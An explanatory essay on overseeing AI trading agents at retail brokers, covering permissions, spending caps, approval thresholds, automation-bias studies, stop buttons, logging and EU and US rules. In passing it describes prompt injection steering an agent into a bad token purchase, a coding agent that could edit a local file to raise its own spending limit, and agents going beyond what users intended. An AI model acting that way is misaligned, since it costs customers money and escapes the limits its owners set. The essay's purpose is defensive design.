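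The paper reports that joint advice raised customers' payoffs by about 45% compared with the AI's advice. That estimate uses a logarithmic scale, which gives great weight to loans that default and pay nothing. In euros, the average potential payoff across all three groups was about €115 before the advice and €111 after it. The advice made payoffs less variable, but whether customers ended up richer is less clear than the 45% figure suggests.

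Whether the extra trust helps depends on the quality of the advice. If advice is right with probability *a*, and a human name makes people follow it more often by *Δ* whether it is right or wrong, the share of correct decisions changes by

(2a − 1) × Δ

When advice is right 70% of the time, a 15.5-point increase in how often customers follow it leads to about six more correct decisions in every 100. When advice is right only 40% of the time, the same increase leads to about three fewer. Yang and colleagues also warn that a human in the loop can lead customers to rely too much on poor advice. The banker's name looks the same on good and poor advice, so customers cannot use it to tell them apart.

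## Designing oversight of automated financial decisions

People trust advice more when a banker's name is on it, even if the banker has caught no errors. Good oversight therefore needs more than a person who approves things. Anyone setting it up, from a large broker to a customer with a new trading agent, has to decide what the system may do, how much money it can reach, which decisions need approval, what the reviewer sees, how to stop the system, what to record and who is responsible for the result. The limits on what the system may do and how much money it can reach deserve the most care because they work even when nobody is watching.

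### What the system may do at all

Customers who install Webull's MCP server on their own computer can turn off its trading tools, so that an agent can read market data and account information but cannot place orders. Bad advice from the agent then costs money only if the customer acts on it. Customers can also use this setup to test an agent at little cost. A month of suggestions is far too little to judge its skill at picking shares, but may be enough to show that it confuses companies with similar names. The brokerage moomoo offers a simulated account for such tests, according to Finder's *Best Agentic Trading Platforms for 2026* (2026).

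Permissions can also rule out particular actions. Coinbase gives agents no tool for withdrawing cash or cryptocurrency, except for payments of up to about $5 each to approved suppliers of data. That restriction would have stopped Lobstar Wilde from sending its tokens to a stranger, but it does not prevent trading losses. In their June letter to the SEC, published by the Office of Rep. Bill Foster, House Democrats asked about prompt injection, in which somebody plants text that an agent may mistake for an instruction from its owner. An attacker who cannot make an agent send money might still get it to buy a thinly traded token that the attacker is selling.

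Designers can easily overlook what an agent may read. Robinhood lets a customer's outside agent trade in only one account but read all of them, including account numbers, balances and past transactions. Webull's hosted service asks customers which accounts and which kinds of information to share. More information can improve an agent's decisions but can also cause mistakes. In the earlier example of the oil shares, the agent misread its instruction because it could see the household budget, so a narrower permission would have prevented the loss.

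Permissions tend to expand after the customer has agreed to them, so the customer may have weighed the risks of a much narrower product. According to Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, agents could initially place orders only for shares. Finder later reported that they could also trade options and cryptocurrency, though they could not combine several options in one order or transfer cryptocurrency.

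### Limits on money, order size and instruments

A spending limit is only as reliable as the system that enforces it. Coinbase checks its spending limits on its own servers, where neither the agent nor anything the customer types in the chat can change them. If a customer instead tells the agent never to spend more than $500, that limit depends on the same model that might misread the next instruction.

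Limits reduce the losses from errors, although they do not catch the errors themselves. Robinhood limits losses with a separate account, so an agent that buys shares outright can lose only what the customer has put there. Coinbase recommends a separate portfolio and offers two caps, one on each order and one on all orders in any 24 hours. If a customer sets these caps at $500 and $1,000, and the agent starts buying the wrong token on Friday evening, it can spend at most $3,000 by Monday morning. With only the cap on single orders, it could spend $10,000 in the first hour by placing 20 orders.

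| Platform | Where the agent can trade | Cap on spending | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | A separate account that the customer funds | The account's balance | Each order, by default for built-in agents but not for outside agents |
| Coinbase for Agents | Portfolios that the customer selects | Per order and per 24 hours, if the customer sets them | Depends on the AI model and the customer's instructions |
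| Webull, hosted service | Accounts that the customer selects | None listed | Each order, in Webull's own app |
| Webull, installed by the customer | The customer's linked accounts | $10,000 and 1,000 units per order, unless the customer changes them | Webull recommends a preview |
| Public | The customer's Public account | Amounts in the approved plan | Once, for the whole plan |

These limits probably fail most often because nobody sets them. Coinbase applies no cap unless the customer chooses one, and when it launched the product in June, it was still promising a maximum trade size "soon". A default can also be too high. Webull's default cap of $10,000 per order, which it also uses in the version for American accounts, never affects a customer with $4,000. Webull lists no daily limit among its settings, so an agent on a large account could place ten orders of $10,000 in a row.

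Webull stores these caps in a settings file on the customer's computer. Some customers connect coding agents. These agents can often edit files, so one could in principle raise its own limit. Raising the limit is much harder when the broker enforces the cap.

Exceptions can also leave gaps. Coinbase values an order when the agent submits it, so a purchase at the market price can cost more than the cap if the price moves. Closing a position is exempt from the cap. This is sensible, because a cap that blocked sales could trap a customer in a falling investment, but an agent can still close a large position by mistake. The separate portfolios cover only ordinary cryptocurrency trading. American customers have to trade futures from their main portfolio, without this protection, even though losses on futures can grow faster and exceed the deposit behind them.

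Limits on instruments are the best defence against buying the wrong company. Webull lets customers list the symbols that an agent may trade, though there is no list by default. An agent restricted to ten large companies could not buy an obscure one with a similar name. A list does not suit every customer, however. Robinhood suggests a prompt for finding "little-known tickers across the AI supply chain", and a customer who wants the agent to find unfamiliar companies cannot list them in advance. A broker could still offer a broader filter, such as a minimum company size.

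### Which decisions need approval

Approval can catch errors that fall within the limits, but it takes time. A simple rule is to check a decision when

p × L × q > c

Here p is the chance that the decision is wrong, L is the loss if it is wrong, q is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and c is the cost of checking. The left side is the average loss that a check prevents. If 1% of decisions are wrong, the reviewer catches 80% of errors and a check costs $5, checking pays when the loss would exceed

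5 / (0.01 × 0.8) = $625

The $625 threshold is the size of the loss, not of the order. If a wrong order typically loses a tenth of its value before somebody corrects it, the threshold corresponds to a $6,250 order. A retail customer's threshold may be much lower. Someone who values the minute it takes to read an order at 50 cents should check whenever a mistake would cost more than $62.50, or more than $625 if the agent made only one mistake in 1,000 orders.

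The share of errors a reviewer catches depends on how many decisions they have to check. Suppose a firm's software places 1,000 orders a month and 1% of them are wrong, costing an average of $2,000 each (all figures here are assumptions). The expected monthly loss without review is $20,000. A reviewer who has to check all 1,000 orders gets tired and catches 30% of the errors. A reviewer who checks only the 50 largest orders, which carry 60% of the expected loss, catches 80% of the errors among them.

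| Policy | Cost of checking | Expected loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Check all 1,000, catching 30% | $5,000 | $14,000 | $19,000 |
| Check the 50 largest, catching 80% | $250 | $10,400 | $10,650 |
| Check all 1,000, catching 80% | $5,000 | $4,000 | $9,000 |

Checking every order with a tired reviewer saves only $1,000, while checking 5% of the orders saves $9,350. The last row shows that the problem is fatigue, not the number of checks. A firm that could keep its reviewers alert for all 1,000 orders would do best. But alert reviewers cost more, perhaps because they need more breaks or more colleagues, and checking the other 950 orders prevents an average loss of only $6.74 per check, even at 80%. If a check by an alert reviewer cost more than that, the firm should check only the larger orders.

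The rule leaves out the cost of good orders that reviewers wrongly reject. If a reviewer rejects 2% of good orders and each rejection costs $100 in missed gains, each check costs about $2 more and the threshold rises from $625 to about $870. Some reviewers, like the German bankers in the previous section, introduce about as many errors as they fix, so their checks would gain nothing even if the checks were free.

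The chance of error also varies between orders, so size should not be the only reason for a check. An order deserves more suspicion if the instruction had more than one reasonable meaning, if the customer has never held that kind of investment, or if the order would increase a holding that the customer asked to reduce. Software can check for these signs, and a person can review the orders it flags. If 1% of orders are wrong, an automatic check that costs one cent and catches 80% of errors is worth running whenever a mistake would cost more than $1.25.

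On Public, the customer approves a whole workflow rather than each order, and the agent then "runs that plan the same way every time", according to Public's *Agents*. One careful check of the plan can therefore prevent the same mistake in dozens of orders, but any mistake the customer misses will also be repeated. The conversation that produces the plan is less predictable, so the same request may lead to different plans.

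To reduce this risk, the software asks follow-up questions when an instruction is vague. For a customer who wants to "buy the dip" in technology stocks, Public (2026) lists questions about which stocks, how large a fall, and how much money. In one of the guide's examples, an agent is told to invest another $5,000 in Nvidia every time its shares fall by 3% in a day. If that happened eight times in a month, the customer would put $40,000 into one falling stock unless the plan also had a total limit. Each purchase would match the instruction, so only someone looking at the whole month would see the problem.

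The simplest way for approvals to fail is for customers to turn them off or tell the agent not to ask. Customers cannot do either with Webull's hosted service, because the agent only drafts orders and the customer must confirm each one in Webull's own app. The app shows the order the broker received rather than the agent's description of it. The drawback is that the agent cannot trade while the customer is asleep.

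### What the reviewer sees, and when

A good approval screen shows what an order will change next to what the customer asked for. The customer who wanted to cut a holding of oil shares by half could easily approve a screen that reads "Buy $4,000 of shares" without noticing the mistake. The mistake would be obvious if the screen read "You asked to reduce oil. This order raises your oil shares from $8,000 to $12,000." The relevant information also has to reach a person. Robinhood gives agents a tool that simulates an order and returns warnings, but if the customer has waived approval, perhaps only the agent will receive them.

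Impressive past results can also mislead. SoFi's Composer lets customers test a strategy on past prices before using it, and choose among more than 2,000 strategies built by other users. Suppose that none of these strategies has any skill, that their results are independent, and that luck moves a strategy's average annual return over ten years by a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points, as for the example portfolio. The luckiest of 2,000 would then beat the average by about 13 points a year, and a customer who sorts them by past performance would see it first. Showing how many strategies the customer is choosing from would be more useful.

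Researchers have also tested whether a second opinion makes people rely less on wrong recommendations. Lu, Wang and Yin (2023), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked 428 Americans on Mechanical Turk to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI gave a recommendation on each review and was right on 15. Some participants also saw the judgement of another worker, who had done the task without the AI. The researchers chose these workers so that they agreed with the AI on about 77%, 51% or 30% of the reviews, depending on the participant's group.

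Second opinions reduced the over-reliance rate in every group, by 0.26 to 0.44 standard deviations, but raised the under-reliance rate by 0.14 to 0.22. Accuracy fell slightly, though the fall could be due to chance. It did not improve because, although over-reliance fell about twice as much as under-reliance rose, participants saw three times as many right recommendations as wrong ones, and so had three times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice.

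Over-reliance fell most when the second opinions were worst. A worker who agreed with the AI on only six of 20 reviews could have been right on 11 at most, barely better than guessing. A measure that makes people reject more advice always lowers the over-reliance rate, so a broker that reports only this rate could be making its customers' decisions worse.

In another experiment, with 336 people, participants saw a second opinion only if they asked for one. Among the 31 who asked for opinions from workers who usually agreed with the AI, the over-reliance rate was 47%, compared with 61% among similar people who had no such option. Their under-reliance did not rise significantly, and their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the similar group, a difference that could be due to chance. Optional second opinions are promising because people may ask for them when they already suspect a mistake.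 But the researchers matched participants mainly on personal characteristics such as age and education, so those who asked may have been more careful to begin with. Most participants who could ask never did. When the available opinions usually contradicted the AI, asking for them also raised under-reliance.

Lu and colleagues give the example of an investor who compares an AI's recommendation with opinions on a Reddit forum. Asking another chatbot would be easier, but models that draw on similar data may make the same mistake, and their agreement would then be falsely reassuring. A second opinion is most useful when it comes from a different kind of source, such as a fund's own fee table.

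People can also make their own decision before they see the advice. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which Lu and colleagues cite, designs that made people think before accepting an AI's answer reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a broker competing for customers has little reason to offer them. Deciding first also strengthens people's attachment to their own opinion, as with the Korean employees who kept much of their original pension choice. The method suits rare, large decisions such as choosing a portfolio, but it is impractical for a hundred orders a week, and customers who want an agent to find ideas may have no opinion to record.

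Planted errors address people's tendency to miss things that rarely occur. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Airports therefore insert pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images that security staff check. A firm could also mix fake orders into a reviewer's queue, as long as its system could never execute them.

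In the example above, only one genuine error would turn up among the 50 largest orders every two months, so the firm would wait years to learn whether its reviewer catches 80%. It could learn sooner by adding ten fake bad orders a month, which would cost $50 to check. If the reviewer caught eight of the first ten, the true rate could still be from about 45% to 97%. After a year with 96 of 120 caught, the range would narrow to between about 73% and 87%. Reviewers may, however, learn to recognise the fakes or become suspicious enough to reject more good orders. The studies of financial advice described earlier planted errors to measure over-reliance but did not test whether planting them reduces it, so that benefit for people who review trades is still a conjecture.

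Explanations have the weakest record of the four. A short explanation made no detectable difference in the Korean pension experiment, and Green cites experiments in which explanations raised trust in wrong recommendations. An explanation probably helps only if the reader can check it. A reader can verify "This fund charges 0.05% a year" in seconds, but "this company has strong momentum" is too vague to check.

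### How to stop the system and undo its trades

A stop button can prevent later wrong orders, but not the first. Robinhood (2026) promised that customers could disable their agents instantly, but warned in its disclosures that AI strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". Both statements can be true, because a customer has to notice a problem before pressing the button. An agent that wrongly buys $200 of shares every ten minutes can place 42 orders, worth $8,400, while the customer sleeps for seven hours.

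Stopping an agent can mean cancelling orders that have not gone through, blocking new ones or selling what it has bought, and a customer in a hurry may not know which one a button does. At Coinbase, a spending limit never blocks a cancellation, and setting the limit to zero pauses all new orders. Deleting the chat leaves the agent's access in place, so the customer has to revoke it in the account settings.

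An automatic stop works even while the customer sleeps. It is better to trigger it when the agent behaves oddly, for example by repeating an order or placing ten times as many orders as usual, than when the portfolio loses money. A stop based on losses would build outcome bias into the software and could lead customers to abandon a sound plan at a low point. Many people would choose to stop after a 10% loss, but the example portfolio loses that much in about one year in eleven even when nothing has gone wrong.

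Undoing a trade is harder than stopping one, because a customer whose broker will not reverse it has to sell the wrong shares at whatever price is available. Selling shares in a large company this way costs little, but a customer selling an obscure token like Lobstar Wilde's may lose almost the whole investment. Orders for investments that are hard to sell should therefore require approval beforehand, even when they are small.

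A rushed attempt to stop an automated system can make things worse. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of orders to the market within 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC found that staff tried to fix the problem by removing new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which increased the number of wrong orders. Knight had people watching its systems but no tested procedure for shutting them down.

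### What to record

Records help explain losses, settle disputes and prevent further mistakes. They also show how often errors occur, which a firm needs to know for its review rule. A useful record includes the customer's instruction, the model version, the data the model used, the order, and what the reviewer saw and decided. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of the regulator's 2026 oversight report, similarly suggests that firms store prompts and outputs and track which model version they used and when.

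A firm should also record how long each review took. A reviewer who approves 400 orders in an hour spends an average of nine seconds on each, and a manager who sees this figure knows not to rely on those approvals.

The brokerage Public logs everything an agent evaluates and does. Robinhood's support staff can compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did, which would help a customer whose instruction the agent misread. But conversations with an outside agent take place in another company's software, so the broker may not have a full record, and customers should keep their own copy. The version of Webull's server that customers install keeps no log until the customer chooses a file for it.

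The most common weakness of records is that nobody reads them in time. Before the market opened on the day of Knight's failure, its systems sent staff 97 automated emails pointing to the faulty software. The firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. FINRA also warns that an AI agent's reasoning can involve so many steps that its decisions are hard to trace. Even a complete log may not show why the agent bought a particular share.

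### Who answers for what

Each party should be responsible for what it can control. Customers decide what to ask for and how much money to risk. A broker controls the limits, the approval screen, the execution of orders and the records, while a developer controls how thoroughly it tests the model. Platforms' contracts mostly leave losses with the customer, but a broker can still commit to explaining any trade its customers dispute.

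Naming in advance who is responsible for each check prevents each party from assuming that another has done it. This fails when the named person lacks the time, information or authority to do the job, and so becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for failures they had little control over. A firm can test an arrangement by asking whether the named person could have stopped a past mistake with the information on the screen and the time available. If not, the duty belongs to whoever designed the screen or set the workload.

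In the sales forecasting experiment, managers stayed closer to a human expert's poor figure when they might have to justify changing it but not keeping it. A firm that requires written reasons only for rejecting an agent's trades gives reviewers the same incentive to approve them. It could also ask for a sentence of explanation when they approve the largest orders.

### The rules in force

Most of the relevant law either protects markets from runaway software or protects people in matters other than investing.

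| Rule | Status | Who must follow it | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies to most high-risk uses from 2 December 2027 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | People can understand, override and stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias |
| EU algorithmic trading rules | In force | Investment firms that trade with algorithms | Testing, order limits, live monitoring, emergency cancellation |
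| US market access rule | In force | Brokers with access to an exchange | Automatic checks before orders reach the market |
| FINRA's 2026 report on AI agents | Suggestions only | Brokerage firms | Human approval where suitable, tracking of actions, guardrails |

Article 14 is the only one of the four that names automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 14* page says a high-risk system must allow the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret its output, decide not to use it, override it and stop it. It must also allow them to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that the Act separately covers risk management, data, record keeping and accuracy, so oversight is one safeguard among several.

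Awareness is a weak requirement, because Skitka's students knew their aid could make mistakes and still followed most of its wrong instructions. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors for reviewers to catch. A bank could therefore teach its staff about automation bias, install a stop button and still have reviewers like the tired one in the example.

Article 14 also has little to do with investing. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the high-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance. The list does not include investment advice or trading, so Article 14 would not normally cover a robo-adviser or trading agent, although it would probably cover software that assesses the same customer's creditworthiness. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed these duties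 until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly.

The EU's algorithmic trading rules come from Article 17 of its main investment law, MiFID II, and a detailed 2017 regulation. Investment firms that trade with algorithms must test them, limit the price, value and number of orders, and monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. They also need a "kill" function that can immediately cancel all unexecuted orders. These duties apply to firms, so they don't cover a customer who connects a chatbot to a personal account.

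The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers with access to an exchange to check orders automatically before they go out. The checks must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, look wrong in price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker generally has to control these checks itself rather than leave them to the customer. Knight Capital paid $12 million in 2013 to settle the first case under this rule.

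Both sets of rules work like the hard limits described above and miss the same kind of error. They should stop an agent that orders 100 times too many shares. But if an agent spends $4,000 on the wrong chipmaker, the order passes every check because its price and size are normal and the customer can afford it.

FINRA's report warns that AI agents in brokerage may act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended, or pursue a badly chosen goal in ways that harm investors. But it only says that firms "may wish to consider" where to involve a person, how to track an agent's actions and how to restrict them. Ruppert's later article, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, describes trade execution agents with "varying levels of human oversight" among those that firms are beginning to explore, and states that it creates no new requirements. FINRA's existing rules, including the duty of supervision,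 still apply.

The House Democrats' letter came closest to proposing a standard for retail investors. In it, they asked whether the SEC had required or recommended limits on funding, positions and order size, along with approval procedures, transaction logs, a dispute process and restrictions on the customer data that models can access. The brokers already offer many of these, but often only to customers who find the right setting. The market access rule makes brokers enforce limits that protect the market. A simple improvement would be a similar rule that makes them enforce a modest daily cap on every new agent until the customer deliberately raises it.
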